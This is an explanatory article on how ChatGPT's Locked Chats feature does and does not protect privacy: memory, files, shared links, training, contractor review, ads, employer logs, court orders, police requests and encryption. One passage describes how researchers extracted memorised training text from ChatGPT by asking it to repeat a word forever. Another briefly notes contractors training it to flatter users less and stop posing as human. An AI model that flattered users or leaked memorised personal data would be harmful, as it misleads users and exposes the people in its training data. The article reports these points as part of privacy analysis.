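OpenAI tells users who want to remove information completely to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it. That doesn't suit Leah, who locked the chat because she wanted to keep it. She could delete the memory, leave the chat locked and check a few days later whether ChatGPT still mentions the pregnancy, since changes to Memory can take time. If it does, she can copy the conversation somewhere safe and delete the chat.

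Some accounts have a "Reference chat history" setting, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations. If Leah turns it off, OpenAI schedules everything ChatGPT remembered from those conversations for deletion within 30 days, but keeps the conversations themselves. This is more thorough than searching for one fact, but she also loses anything useful ChatGPT learned from her chats. Saved memories are stored separately, so she would still have to delete any that mention the pregnancy.

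OpenAI already lets users separate memory more fully in projects, which are folders for related chats and files. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes a project-only memory setting that stops chats inside a project and chats outside it from drawing on each other. When a user switches an existing project to this setting, ChatGPT also removes that project's information from the memory it uses elsewhere, though this may take a few hours. Locking a chat would protect Leah better if it did the same. An ordinary project can't replace the lock, because her mother could open it without a PIN.

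### Files and connected apps

ChatGPT saves the files people upload or create to an area called Library. According to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*, files uploaded or created in a chat don't appear in Library while that chat is locked. The user can open them only in that chat, not in other locked chats, so files are more restricted than memories.

Locking a chat doesn't hide files that were in Library before they were added to the chat. If a user uploaded her ultrasound picture directly to Library and attached it to the chat from there, it stays visible after she locks the chat, but the lock hides it if she uploaded it in the chat itself. Tronco describes the same rule for Space, a separate area where users keep pages and documents.

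After Leah deletes a memory, Memory can still draw the same information from a file left in Library. To put the picture behind the lock, she can download it, delete it from Library and upload it again inside the locked chat. Library may keep the deleted file in a "Recently deleted" folder, where someone else could restore it, so she should choose "Delete forever" there. If she has asked ChatGPT to make any pictures, such as a nursery design, she should also check the Images tab.

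Locking a chat doesn't hide anything in the apps connected to ChatGPT either. If Leah has connected Gmail, Memory may draw on her email, including a message from the maternity clinic. A document in Google Drive stays visible to everyone who could already see it. ChatGPT can edit some Drive documents directly, so if she asks it in a locked chat to add her due date to a shared family calendar in Google Sheets, her family will see the date.

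Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from reading it in future, but doesn't remove Gmail data saved in earlier chats. OpenAI says deleting a conversation also deletes any app data kept inside it. The original email stays in Gmail unless Leah deletes it there.

### Links that Leah has already shared

On Monday evening, Leah sent her sister a link to the chat before locking it. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that people with an existing link can still see what it showed before the owner locked the chat, but not messages sent while it is locked. Her sister can still read about the pregnancy, but not the messages about the twins, which Leah sent after locking the chat.

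On a personal account, locking a chat makes little difference to a shared link, which shows the conversation as it was when the owner created or last updated the link. Wednesday's message therefore wouldn't have appeared even without the lock. The lock matters more in a workspace, where a link can include later messages automatically. If Leah had shared the chat with a colleague in her company's workspace, locking it would have kept the colleague from seeing the news about the twins.

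Anyone who has a chat link shared from a personal account can open it and pass it on. Leah can't limit the link to her sister or set an expiry date. By default the page doesn't show who created it, but the conversation may contain her name, and the page may show images and files she uploaded. Hiding the ultrasound picture from Library doesn't remove it from a page she has already shared.

To cancel the link, Leah goes to Settings > Data controls, selects "Manage" beside "Shared links", and deletes it. This doesn't affect her own chat. If her sister has continued the conversation in her own account, Leah can't delete that separate copy. If Leah had deleted the chat instead of locking it, ChatGPT would have removed the link too.

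A forgotten shared link can also reveal the title of a locked chat. Data exported from a personal account includes a file listing the titles of shared conversations, and OpenAI doesn't mention an exception for locked ones.

### When shared chats appeared in Google

In 2025, strangers could find some shared ChatGPT conversations through Google. When people shared a chat, they could tick a box to make it discoverable by search engines. Some who ticked it apparently didn't realise that their conversations would appear in ordinary search results. Tronco reports that OpenAI ended the option after users complained. OpenAI also worked with search engines to remove pages they had already listed.

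Tronco notes that in July 2026, many seemingly private conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, also turned up in Google's results.

OpenAI now says it doesn't intend search engines to list shared pages, but cautions that this doesn't make a link private. If Leah's sister posted the link on a public forum, anyone reading the forum could open it. Locking the chat wouldn't take the page down or remove it from a search engine that had listed it, so Leah would need to delete the link. Even then, a search engine might take a while to drop the result.

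### What to do first

The easiest way to keep a subject private is to lock the chat before mentioning it. Leah could have started a chat with a harmless question, locked it, and only then written that she was pregnant. Saving a temporary chat and then locking it is less safe, because ChatGPT may remember something from the saved chat before she locks it.

Since she has already mentioned the pregnancy, the order matters:

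1. Delete any shared links, because other people can open them immediately.
2. Search the chat history for words such as "pregnant", "scan" and "midwife", and lock every chat that mentions the subject. Check the archived chats too, and unarchive any that need locking.
3. Look through Library and Space for files that are still visible. Delete them, or move them into a locked chat. Disconnect any app whose contents could reveal the pregnancy.
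4. Delete what ChatGPT remembers about it. If Leah did this first, ChatGPT could learn about the pregnancy again from a chat or file she hadn't dealt with yet.
5. After a few days, ask in a personalised temporary chat what ChatGPT remembers about her.

After that, she has to keep the subject in locked chats, because if she asks about maternity clothes in a regular chat, ChatGPT may remember the pregnancy again.

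## OpenAI keeps a locked chat and may train on it

Locking a chat doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether OpenAI may use it to train models. OpenAI may train on a locked chat if the model-improvement setting is on, but only in a few cases if the setting is off.

Nora's brother can't read her locked chat about the biopsy, but a contractor who rates ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI might.

### The model-improvement setting

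The setting is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. That page doesn't mention Go, but Go is also a personal plan, so its users can reasonably assume the setting is on until they check. OpenAI does not train on content from Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces by default, though an organisation can choose to share it. A student's locked chat is therefore better protected from training in a university workspace than in a free personal account.

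Nora can turn the setting off under Settings > Data controls. Her choice then applies on the web and on her phone, and her saved chats stay where they are. Voice has a separate control for sharing data, which she should check if she talks to ChatGPT aloud.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company won't train on new conversations once a user has opted out, but it makes no such promise about older ones. Suppose Nora asked about the biopsy in October and turned the setting off in November. OpenAI may already have trained on the October conversation, and changing the setting doesn't undo that training. It is also unclear whether a message she adds to that chat in December would count as a new conversation. To be safe, she should turn the setting off before continuing in a new chat, which she can then lock.

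Users can easily allow training by accident when they give feedback. If Nora taps thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even with the training setting off. OpenAI mentions no exemption for locked chats, so rating one bad answer about painkillers could make the biopsy result at the top of the same chat available for training.

Another exception affects far fewer people. OpenAI runs Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue, for more sensitive work. It may use content from Daybreak sessions on a personal account to improve its models, whatever the user's training setting. OpenAI says this helps strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.

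OpenAI says that when the setting is on, it covers saved memories as well as chats. So deleting a memory that ChatGPT formed before the lock, as Leah did with the one about her pregnancy, also removes text that OpenAI might use.

### How a conversation becomes training data

OpenAI doesn't explain how it chooses which of the available conversations to train on, or how many it uses. It says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data.

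People may also read the conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the replies. Internal documents showed that the contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they see a prompt, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

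A model called Privacy Filter removes this information. OpenAI warns that it can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). It would probably catch Nora's name and phone number but might miss that she is the only vet in a named village, which would be enough for a neighbour to recognise her.

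According to Constantin, reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. A reviewer who opens a chat about holiday plans could therefore learn something from another conversation. Neither report makes clear whether the summary can include what ChatGPT remembers only within locked chats.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, to make it more likely to give the kind of answer reviewers preferred. Training does not add Nora's chat to a library that ChatGPT searches.

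A contractor is unlikely to read any particular chat, because a few hundred people can read only a tiny fraction of what more than a billion users write. But Nora wouldn't know if a contractor had read hers, and locking the chat doesn't reduce the chance of that happening.

The news site 404 Media, which published Cox's investigation, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Constantin argued that European law requires more openness. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that a company must inform people before it passes their data on, even if the recipient can't identify them. On that reading, OpenAI must tell users about its contractors even if it hides usernames from those contractors.

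OpenAI now discloses human access in its help article on consumer data, and it asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". This advice is awkward from a company that offers a lock for sensitive conversations, because users who followed it strictly would have much less to lock.

### Could ChatGPT repeat a private chat to a stranger?

Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text word for word. Milad Nasr and colleagues showed this with ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). When they asked it to repeat a single word forever, it eventually switched to other text, some of it copied from web pages, including real people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages with about $200 worth of queries.

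A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured memorisation more precisely in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025). They gave models 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated how likely each model was to continue with exactly the next 50. For about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's downloadable model Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of continuing word for word. But the largest models they tested had not memorised most of the books.

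That difference is fairly reassuring for Nora. The web has many copies of Harry Potter and quotations from it, and models memorise text more readily when it appears many times in their training data. Her conversation about the biopsy probably exists only once. To extract it by Cooper's method, a stranger would also need to know the words that came just before the private part. Something she pastes into dozens of chats, such as an email signature with her address, would be at greater risk.

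Neither study tested private chats, though. Nasr's team looked for text from the web, and Cooper's looked for text from books. Outsiders can't test this directly because they don't have the conversations OpenAI trained on, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a test of its own. For now, a stranger seems more likely to see the chat as a contractor reading it than in an answer from ChatGPT.

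### Safety reviews

Turning off the model-improvement setting doesn't stop people at OpenAI from reading a chat for other reasons. OpenAI allows authorised staff and service providers to look at users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, fix a problem, or handle legal matters. It says it logs this access and limits it to people who need it for their work.

All of this can apply to a locked chat, because the lock doesn't override OpenAI's safety requirements. OpenAI has not described a separate procedure for locked chats, so the ordinary one probably applies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, state that the company monitors whether users follow its rules, with privacy safeguards and review processes in place.

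OpenAI may contact the police in serious cases. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison with that figure. None of those referrals could have involved a locked chat, because the quarter ended three weeks before Locked Chats launched, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that a lock would have prevented one.

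ChatGPT can also use limited information from earlier conversations to respond more safely in rare, high-risk situations, even if the user has turned Memory off. For example, if a user described suicidal thoughts last week, ChatGPT might treat an ambiguous question more carefully today. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes this use of "prior conversations" without excluding locked ones. If locked chats are included, something written in one could affect an answer in a regular chat, even though Memory keeps the two separate.

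### Advertisements

OpenAI shows ads only to adults on the Free and Go plans. It doesn't give advertisers anyone's conversations or memories, but it may use them to choose which ads to show.

Suppose Sam has a free account and has used a locked chat to choose an engagement ring. His girlfriend borrows his laptop and asks ChatGPT to help plan a weekend away, and an ad for a jeweller appears below the answer.

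Whether this could happen depends partly on Sam's settings. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, past chats and memory can influence ads if he has turned on both "Personalize ads" and "Past chats and memory". OpenAI doesn't say whether that includes locked chats. Messages he sent while the chat was locked may be safe, since ChatGPT doesn't use them to personalise regular chats, but that rule may not cover ads. Messages he sent before locking the chat are a bigger risk, because ChatGPT may already have saved the ring in regular Memory.

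Sam can avoid the problem by turning off "Past chats and memory" in his ad controls. ChatGPT would then choose ads based mainly on the current conversation. He should also delete his ads data, because his girlfriend could open the same controls and see which ads he has seen and which topics OpenAI uses to select them. OpenAI doesn't mention a PIN for this information.

Ads are a smaller risk for Nora. OpenAI doesn't place them near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, and it did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Users anywhere can avoid ads by paying for Plus or Pro, or by accepting tighter limits on the Free plan.

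### How long OpenAI keeps a locked chat

OpenAI keeps saved chats on personal accounts indefinitely, including locked ones. In a workspace, the organisation may set a retention policy that deletes chats after a certain time. A lock doesn't override workspace policies, so the retention policy could presumably delete members' locked chats too.

A deleted chat leaves the user's account immediately. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI may have to keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons. In 2025, for example, a court ordered it to preserve deleted chats, although OpenAI said the order didn't change users' training choices.

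The other exception is that OpenAI doesn't promise to delete a chat within 30 days if it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the user's account. Deleting a chat may therefore not remove the copy that OpenAI has prepared for training. Removing Nora's name makes that copy harder to trace to her, but her age, village and diagnosis could still identify her.

### Choosing between a locked chat and a temporary one

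Temporary Chat gives Nora more protection from OpenAI than a lock does, but she can't return to the conversation later. The table compares the two with a regular chat on a personal account.

| | Regular chat | Locked chat | Temporary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved to the account? | Yes | Yes | No, unless the user saves it |
| Where can someone using the account see it? | In the history and search | Under "Locked chats", after unlocking | Only while it is open |
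| Does Memory use it? | Yes, if Memory is on | New messages inform other locked chats only | No |
| May OpenAI train on it? | If the model-improvement setting is on | If the model-improvement setting is on | No |
| How long does OpenAI keep it? | Until the user deletes it, then normally up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then normally up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |

OpenAI says locked chats also don't appear in notifications or previews. This helps hide them from someone glancing at the phone, but doesn't change what OpenAI stores.

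A temporary chat loses its exclusion from training when Nora saves it in order to lock it. Her model-improvement setting then applies, and locking the chat doesn't restore the exclusion. To keep the chat out of training, she would need to turn the setting off before saving.

If she needs an answer only once, a temporary chat is the better choice. To compare this biopsy with the next one, she needs a saved chat, which she can protect by turning off the setting and then locking the chat.

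### Should OpenAI leave locked chats out of training?

Some journalists noticed this gap within days of the launch. On 23 October, Tronco wrote in Fortune that locked chats "don't stop OpenAI from processing them under its existing policies". The next day, TechRadar published a similar criticism by Eric Hal Schwartz. According to its headline, the feature sounds great for privacy "until you read the fine print".

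OpenAI disclosed these limits. It wrote in its launch-day release notes that users' retention and model-improvement settings would "stay unchanged", and it lists both limits in the overview of its help page on locked chats. Users can turn off training for their whole account. OpenAI had also begun rolling out a Privacy Center to users of personal plans in September. It brings together information about chat privacy, memory, data use, connected apps and account security, with links to the relevant settings. It is under Help in the account menu on the web and in Settings on a phone.

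That answers the charge of secrecy better than the criticism of the design. Nora has to know that the lock and the training setting are separate, and the lock she finds in the chat's menu doesn't affect training. Turning off the training setting affects all her conversations, including recipes she may be happy for OpenAI to use.

OpenAI could almost certainly have excluded locked chats from training by default. It already excludes individual temporary chats, and changes the rule for a chat when its owner saves it. Memory also distinguishes messages sent while a chat is locked from earlier ones. OpenAI would need to check whether a chat is locked before selecting it for training, and skip it if so.

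The comparison with Temporary Chat is imperfect because OpenAI normally keeps a temporary chat for no more than 30 days, while a locked chat may exist for years. OpenAI may also have selected the chat for training before its owner locked it. Excluding locked chats from training couldn't undo that selection, but it could still apply to everything OpenAI selects afterwards. That would be enough for a user who locks a chat before writing anything private in it.

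If locking a chat also kept it out of training, OpenAI would lose some useful data. People probably lock conversations about illness, money and relationships, where a bad answer can do real harm and OpenAI has good reason to want examples. There is also a case for keeping the two controls separate. OpenAI treats archived chats the same way, and a lock that also stopped training might lead people to think nobody at OpenAI could read the chat.

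Those reasons don't seem strong enough. Users can already withhold all their chats from training, so OpenAI has accepted that it won't get every useful example. It could also say on the confirmation screen that the lock stops training but not safety reviews. People who lock a conversation have marked it as private, and few would expect to have to find another setting to keep it out of training. If OpenAI doesn't want to change the default, it could at least put a training switch on the confirmation screen.

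## An employer, a court or the police asks for a locked chat

An organisation with a right to see a ChatGPT conversation can usually get it from OpenAI's servers, where the PIN has no effect.

Suppose Tom works for an insurance company that gives its staff ChatGPT Enterprise. He uses his work account to draft a complaint about his manager, then locks the chat.

### How an employer can read a chat it can't unlock

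If Tom's manager sits down at Tom's laptop, the PIN will keep the manager out of the chat. The company's administrators can't reset Tom's PIN or open his locked chats in ChatGPT.

But the company can download logs of its members' messages from OpenAI through the Compliance Platform, without opening the chat in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, those logs include messages from locked chats in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, and the PIN "does not prevent authorized access" to them.

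Tom's manager can't get these logs from just any administrator, because only a workspace owner can grant permission to read the messages. Companies use the logs to gather evidence for lawsuits, catch leaks of confidential data and investigate security incidents. If Tom's complaint mentions a customer by name, someone could find it in a search that had nothing to do with him.

The platform keeps logs for 30 days, but an organisation can download them continuously and keep its own copies for longer. If Tom's company does this, the complaint could stay in its archive after he deletes the chat or loses it in a PIN reset. Otherwise, if the company looks for a September complaint in December, the logs will have expired. Until June 2026, the company could also have queried the current versions of conversations, but OpenAI has removed that option.

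### Business workspaces and personal accounts

Business workspaces don't have the Compliance Platform. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* says that colleagues can't automatically see a member's chats and that usage analytics don't let administrators read them. It also states that data can't be exported from the workspace. The owner of a small firm therefore probably has no easy way to read an employee's locked chat.

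OpenAI's other terms are less reassuring. *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* lists Business among the accounts whose administrators "may be able to" access, export and delete prompts, answers and chat history. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a change to OpenAI's Enterprise Privacy terms on 28 May. Previously, only users could view their own conversations, but the new version lets workspace administrators view, export and delete them, and decide how long to keep them. The privacy commitments on the same page also cover Business, but it isn't clear that this change applies to every plan.

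Somantix Ledger's *OpenAI Privacy Policy Data Preservation Admin Controls* adds that nothing in OpenAI's policies stops an employer from analysing staff conversations or training its own models on them. Employment and privacy law may restrict this, depending on the country. A Business user who complains about the boss in a chat is safer assuming that the boss could get it, even if there is no button for that today.

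Tom would do better to write the complaint in a personal account, on his own device. He shouldn't register that account with his work email address, because an organisation that verifies its email domain can take over management of accounts that use it. Since 23 October, OpenAI has given people seven days to export their conversations and otherwise prepare when they must move from a personal workspace to an Enterprise or Edu workspace. Tom would need to check that the export included his locked chats.

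### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen similar cases and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The news organisations allege, among other things, that ChatGPT repeats their articles or summarises them closely. They wanted to see real conversations to find out how often this happened to users.

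The plaintiffs worried that OpenAI was deleting some of the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

It covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered temporary chats, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats*. Someone who had chosen Temporary Chat for OpenAI's usual deletion within 30 days could no longer count on it.

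In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap (2025), called the demand an overreach based on speculation that the plaintiffs might find something useful. Wang had been persuaded that the number of deleted conversations was significant. The court had good reason to act early, because it could allow preserved records to be deleted later but couldn't restore deleted ones. Still, the order made OpenAI break a promise to millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit.

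OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang filed an order confirming the change on 9 October. Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that the plaintiffs could still seek the chats already saved, and that OpenAI had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged. OpenAI said in October that it would keep some user data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could access it. It gave no date for deleting that data.

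### The demand for 20 million conversations

The plaintiffs also wanted to read some of the chats. They first demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. By July they were asking the court for 120 million (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). OpenAI offered 20 million with personal information removed, and the plaintiffs accepted.

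In October OpenAI offered instead to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. The plaintiffs asked for the whole sample the next day, and on 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it.

OpenAI's public statement *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) described the sample as random consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with none from Business, Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI said it would use a tool to remove names, passwords and other sensitive details, and that only the Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants would have access to the conversations. OpenAI later added controls designed to stop them copying or printing conversations not directly relevant to the case.

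OpenAI argued that most of the conversations were irrelevant and that a targeted search would protect the people who wrote them. But the plaintiffs would then have had to trust OpenAI to find the evidence against itself. Conversations that contained no news articles were also useful to them, because how people ordinarily use ChatGPT bears on OpenAI's main defence, fair use. Fair use allows some copying without permission, and one test is whether the new product harms the market for the original.

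Wang refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a 2010 appeals court decision about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein pointed out that ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily, whereas the callers hadn't known they were being recorded. Stein also held that a court doesn't have to choose the least intrusive way of producing evidence. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and the court's limits on how the parties could use the material gave users enough protection.

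Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the users, and doubted that removing identifying details would keep the chats private. That doubt is reasonable, because details such as Nora's village and job could still identify her. But only a limited group of lawyers and consultants may see the chats, so a neighbour who might recognise her would see hers only if one of them broke the court's rules.

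Others blamed OpenAI for having so much to hand over. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data", Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. This criticism is a little unfair, since people want ChatGPT to save their conversations. It applies better to chats that OpenAI keeps after users no longer want them.

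### Where the case stands

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs had only recently become known, and the two sides still had to agree on the privacy safeguards.

In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of evidence. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026) accuses OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations so that nobody could search them. It also alleges that OpenAI already had searchable logs without personal details, and that it misdescribed them, which forced the plaintiffs to accept only 20 million conversations. If that is true, OpenAI could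 have offered a safer set of records from the start, and its public stand for privacy looks less principled.

OpenAI now relies on the sample it had tried to withhold. *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which OpenAI filed on 4 September, reports that OpenAI's expert found only 24 word-for-word reproductions of the plaintiffs' articles in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. An analysis for the Times and the Daily News newspaper group found a similar rate, and the longest passages that OpenAI cites from the plaintiffs' experts were 29 and 43 words long. These numbers help OpenAI on copying, but they don't include close summaries, which the plaintiffs also complain about.

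Both sides have asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals on 6 November and had not yet ruled on fair use five days later, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

### Why a PIN would have made no difference

The newest of the 20 million conversations predates Locked Chats by almost two years, so none was locked. If the feature had existed, OpenAI could have included locked chats in the sample like any others, because Wang's orders were addressed to OpenAI, which can copy a conversation from its own servers without asking the user for a PIN. During the dispute, OpenAI promised to develop encryption that would prevent this, but Locked Chats doesn't include it.

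A court can also order the user to hand over a chat. Suppose Tom sues his employer for unfair treatment and has discussed the dispute in a locked chat on his personal account. In an American lawsuit, the company's lawyers can ask him for relevant documents, which may include his conversations with ChatGPT. He can't withhold them on the grounds that they are locked.

Resetting a forgotten PIN is especially risky for Tom because it would delete the evidence. A US federal court can penalise someone who fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence for a lawsuit. If the court finds that he destroyed the chats on purpose, it can tell the jury to assume they would have hurt his case. Tom may have trouble proving that he forgot his four-digit PIN. Anyone expecting a lawsuit should copy relevant locked chats somewhere safe and ask a lawyer what else to keep.

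### Police and prosecutors

Police can look for a conversation on a suspect's phone or ask OpenAI for it. In 2025, police in Springfield, Missouri, were investigating damage to cars in a university car park. They searched a student's phone and found a ChatGPT conversation in which, they said, the student had described smashing cars and asked about getting caught. Prosecutors cited the conversation to support the charge.

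A lock might have slowed down an officer scrolling through that phone. US appeals courts have disagreed about whether police may force a suspect to unlock a phone with a thumbprint. A memorised code generally has stronger legal protection, so the PIN may be safer than Touch ID in this one situation. But investigators who can't open a chat on the phone can ask OpenAI for it instead.

OpenAI's policy is to require a search warrant or its equivalent before giving US police the content of conversations. It requires less for account details such as a name or email address. In a 2025 child-exploitation case in Maine, the suspect described some ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent, and federal investigators used a warrant to ask OpenAI for details of the account that had sent them. Police can therefore use prompts to find a person as well as to prove what the person did.

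In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that demands from law enforcement were "double digits a year, but growing". OpenAI's transparency report for the second half of 2024 lists 71 requests, and OpenAI disclosed data from 132 accounts in response. Both figures predate much of ChatGPT's growth, so the number today may be quite different. They suggest that requests were rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

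OpenAI also contacts the police without being asked. It said in August 2025 that its systems send conversations about plans to harm other people to human reviewers, who may refer a case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases at the time, to respect users' privacy.

OpenAI loosened that rule after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It had banned the attacker's account months before the shooting but had not told the police, because it judged that the conversations did not show a credible or imminent plan. The new criteria allowed it to refer someone who had not spelled out a target, method and time. The more than 200 referrals that Rijo reported for the third quarter of 2026 came under these looser criteria.

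Looser criteria may catch more real threats, but they will also lead police to visit more people who were writing fiction or venting. Locking a chat does not affect either outcome.

### Would a chatbot conversation be privileged?

The law protects some conversations even from a court. Under attorney-client privilege, a client can usually keep confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of evidence if their purpose was legal advice. The related work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Many US states also protect what patients tell their doctors. Federal courts generally don't, but since 1996 they have recognised a privilege for conversations with psychotherapists.

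Altman wants something similar for AI. He argued at the same meeting with reporters that if people can get better medical or legal help from a chatbot, they "ought to be able to have the same protections". He said the way people confide in ChatGPT had convinced him that "AI privilege is a very important thing to pursue".

The case for giving ChatGPT conversations legal privilege is strongest for people who can't afford a lawyer or a therapist. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an eviction notice needs to be candid for the same reason a lawyer's client does. But a lawyer owes the client duties of loyalty and confidentiality, and can lose their licence for breaking them. OpenAI has no such licence, and it may use the conversation to train its models.

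A broad privilege would also hide evidence. ChatGPT's users move from legal questions to recipes to business plans in a single chat, so courts would have to decide which parts counted as advice. OpenAI could also use the privilege for its own benefit, to resist demands like the one for 20 million conversations. A narrower privilege, limited to people seeking medical or legal help and controlled by the user instead of the company, would avoid much of this trouble.

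For now, courts are applying existing rules. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in Manhattan considered documents that Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud, had made with Claude. Heppner had used the chatbot to work through his possible defence after learning he was under investigation, and later sent the results to his lawyers. The FBI found the documents when it searched his home.

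Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Attorney-client privilege didn't cover them because Claude is not a lawyer and the exchanges weren't confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect users' messages and disclose them to others, including the government. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. The work-product doctrine didn't protect them either, because Heppner had prepared them without his lawyers' direction. Rakoff left open whether a chatbot used at a lawyer's direction might count as the lawyer's assistant.

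Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, reached a different result that month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case. The plaintiff had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. Her former employer wanted the records, but Patti treated them as work product. He reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, and that using it did not amount to showing her work to her opponent.

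The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Sharing a secret with almost any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, but work product normally loses its protection only if an opponent gets it or becomes likely to. Warner was also acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who hadn't asked for the documents. Neither decision binds other courts, so someone in the same position elsewhere can't count on either result.

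Locking a chat would probably not have helped Heppner. Rakoff's point about confidentiality concerned what the company could do with the messages, and a PIN doesn't change OpenAI's rights over a ChatGPT conversation. If Tom is thinking of suing his employer, he should speak to a lawyer before discussing the case with ChatGPT, and ask whether to use it at all.

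## Encryption that would keep OpenAI out

A court can get Tom's locked chat from OpenAI because OpenAI can read it. If only Tom held the key, OpenAI could hand over only scrambled text, and the court would have to go to Tom.

### Why the PIN isn't a key

When Nora enters her PIN, ChatGPT checks it and then shows her text that OpenAI could read all along. OpenAI encrypts data in storage and as it crosses the internet. This protects her from someone who steals a disk or listens in on the café's wifi, but not from OpenAI, which can decrypt the text.

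With client-side encryption, Nora's phone would scramble the chat using a key that OpenAI doesn't have. OpenAI could still store the chat, but neither its staff nor its software could read the stored copy.

Nora's four-digit PIN would be too weak to use as an encryption key. A thief with a copy of the encrypted chat could have a computer try all 10,000 codes without sending any guesses to OpenAI's servers. A typical encryption key is a random number with 2²⁵⁶ possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros. Nora couldn't memorise one, so her phone would have to store it.

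Some organisations already control the key to their ChatGPT workspace, but OpenAI's servers can still decrypt the workspace's data. According to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, the servers hold working copies of the data keys in memory and check every hour that the organisation still allows their use. If the organisation withdraws permission, OpenAI loses access within about an hour.

### What OpenAI has promised

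In August 2025 Altman told reporters that OpenAI was "very serious" about adding encryption to ChatGPT, probably starting with temporary chats, but had no timeline. Temporary chats are the easiest place to start because ChatGPT doesn't need to retrieve them or use them in later chats. Axios pointed out that features such as long-term memory require OpenAI to have access to users' data.

OpenAI went further that November, during its dispute with The New York Times over 20 million conversations. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote that client-side encryption was on the company's "long-term roadmap" and would help make conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life or plans to harm others, might reach a small team of human reviewers.

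Those two promises are hard to reconcile. If a reviewer at OpenAI can read a threat, OpenAI has access to at least part of the conversation. Some software would have to see the readable text and be able to send part of it out. Stuckey also didn't say whether OpenAI would encrypt only the stored history or also hide the text from itself while the model was answering. He promised more details in "the very near future".

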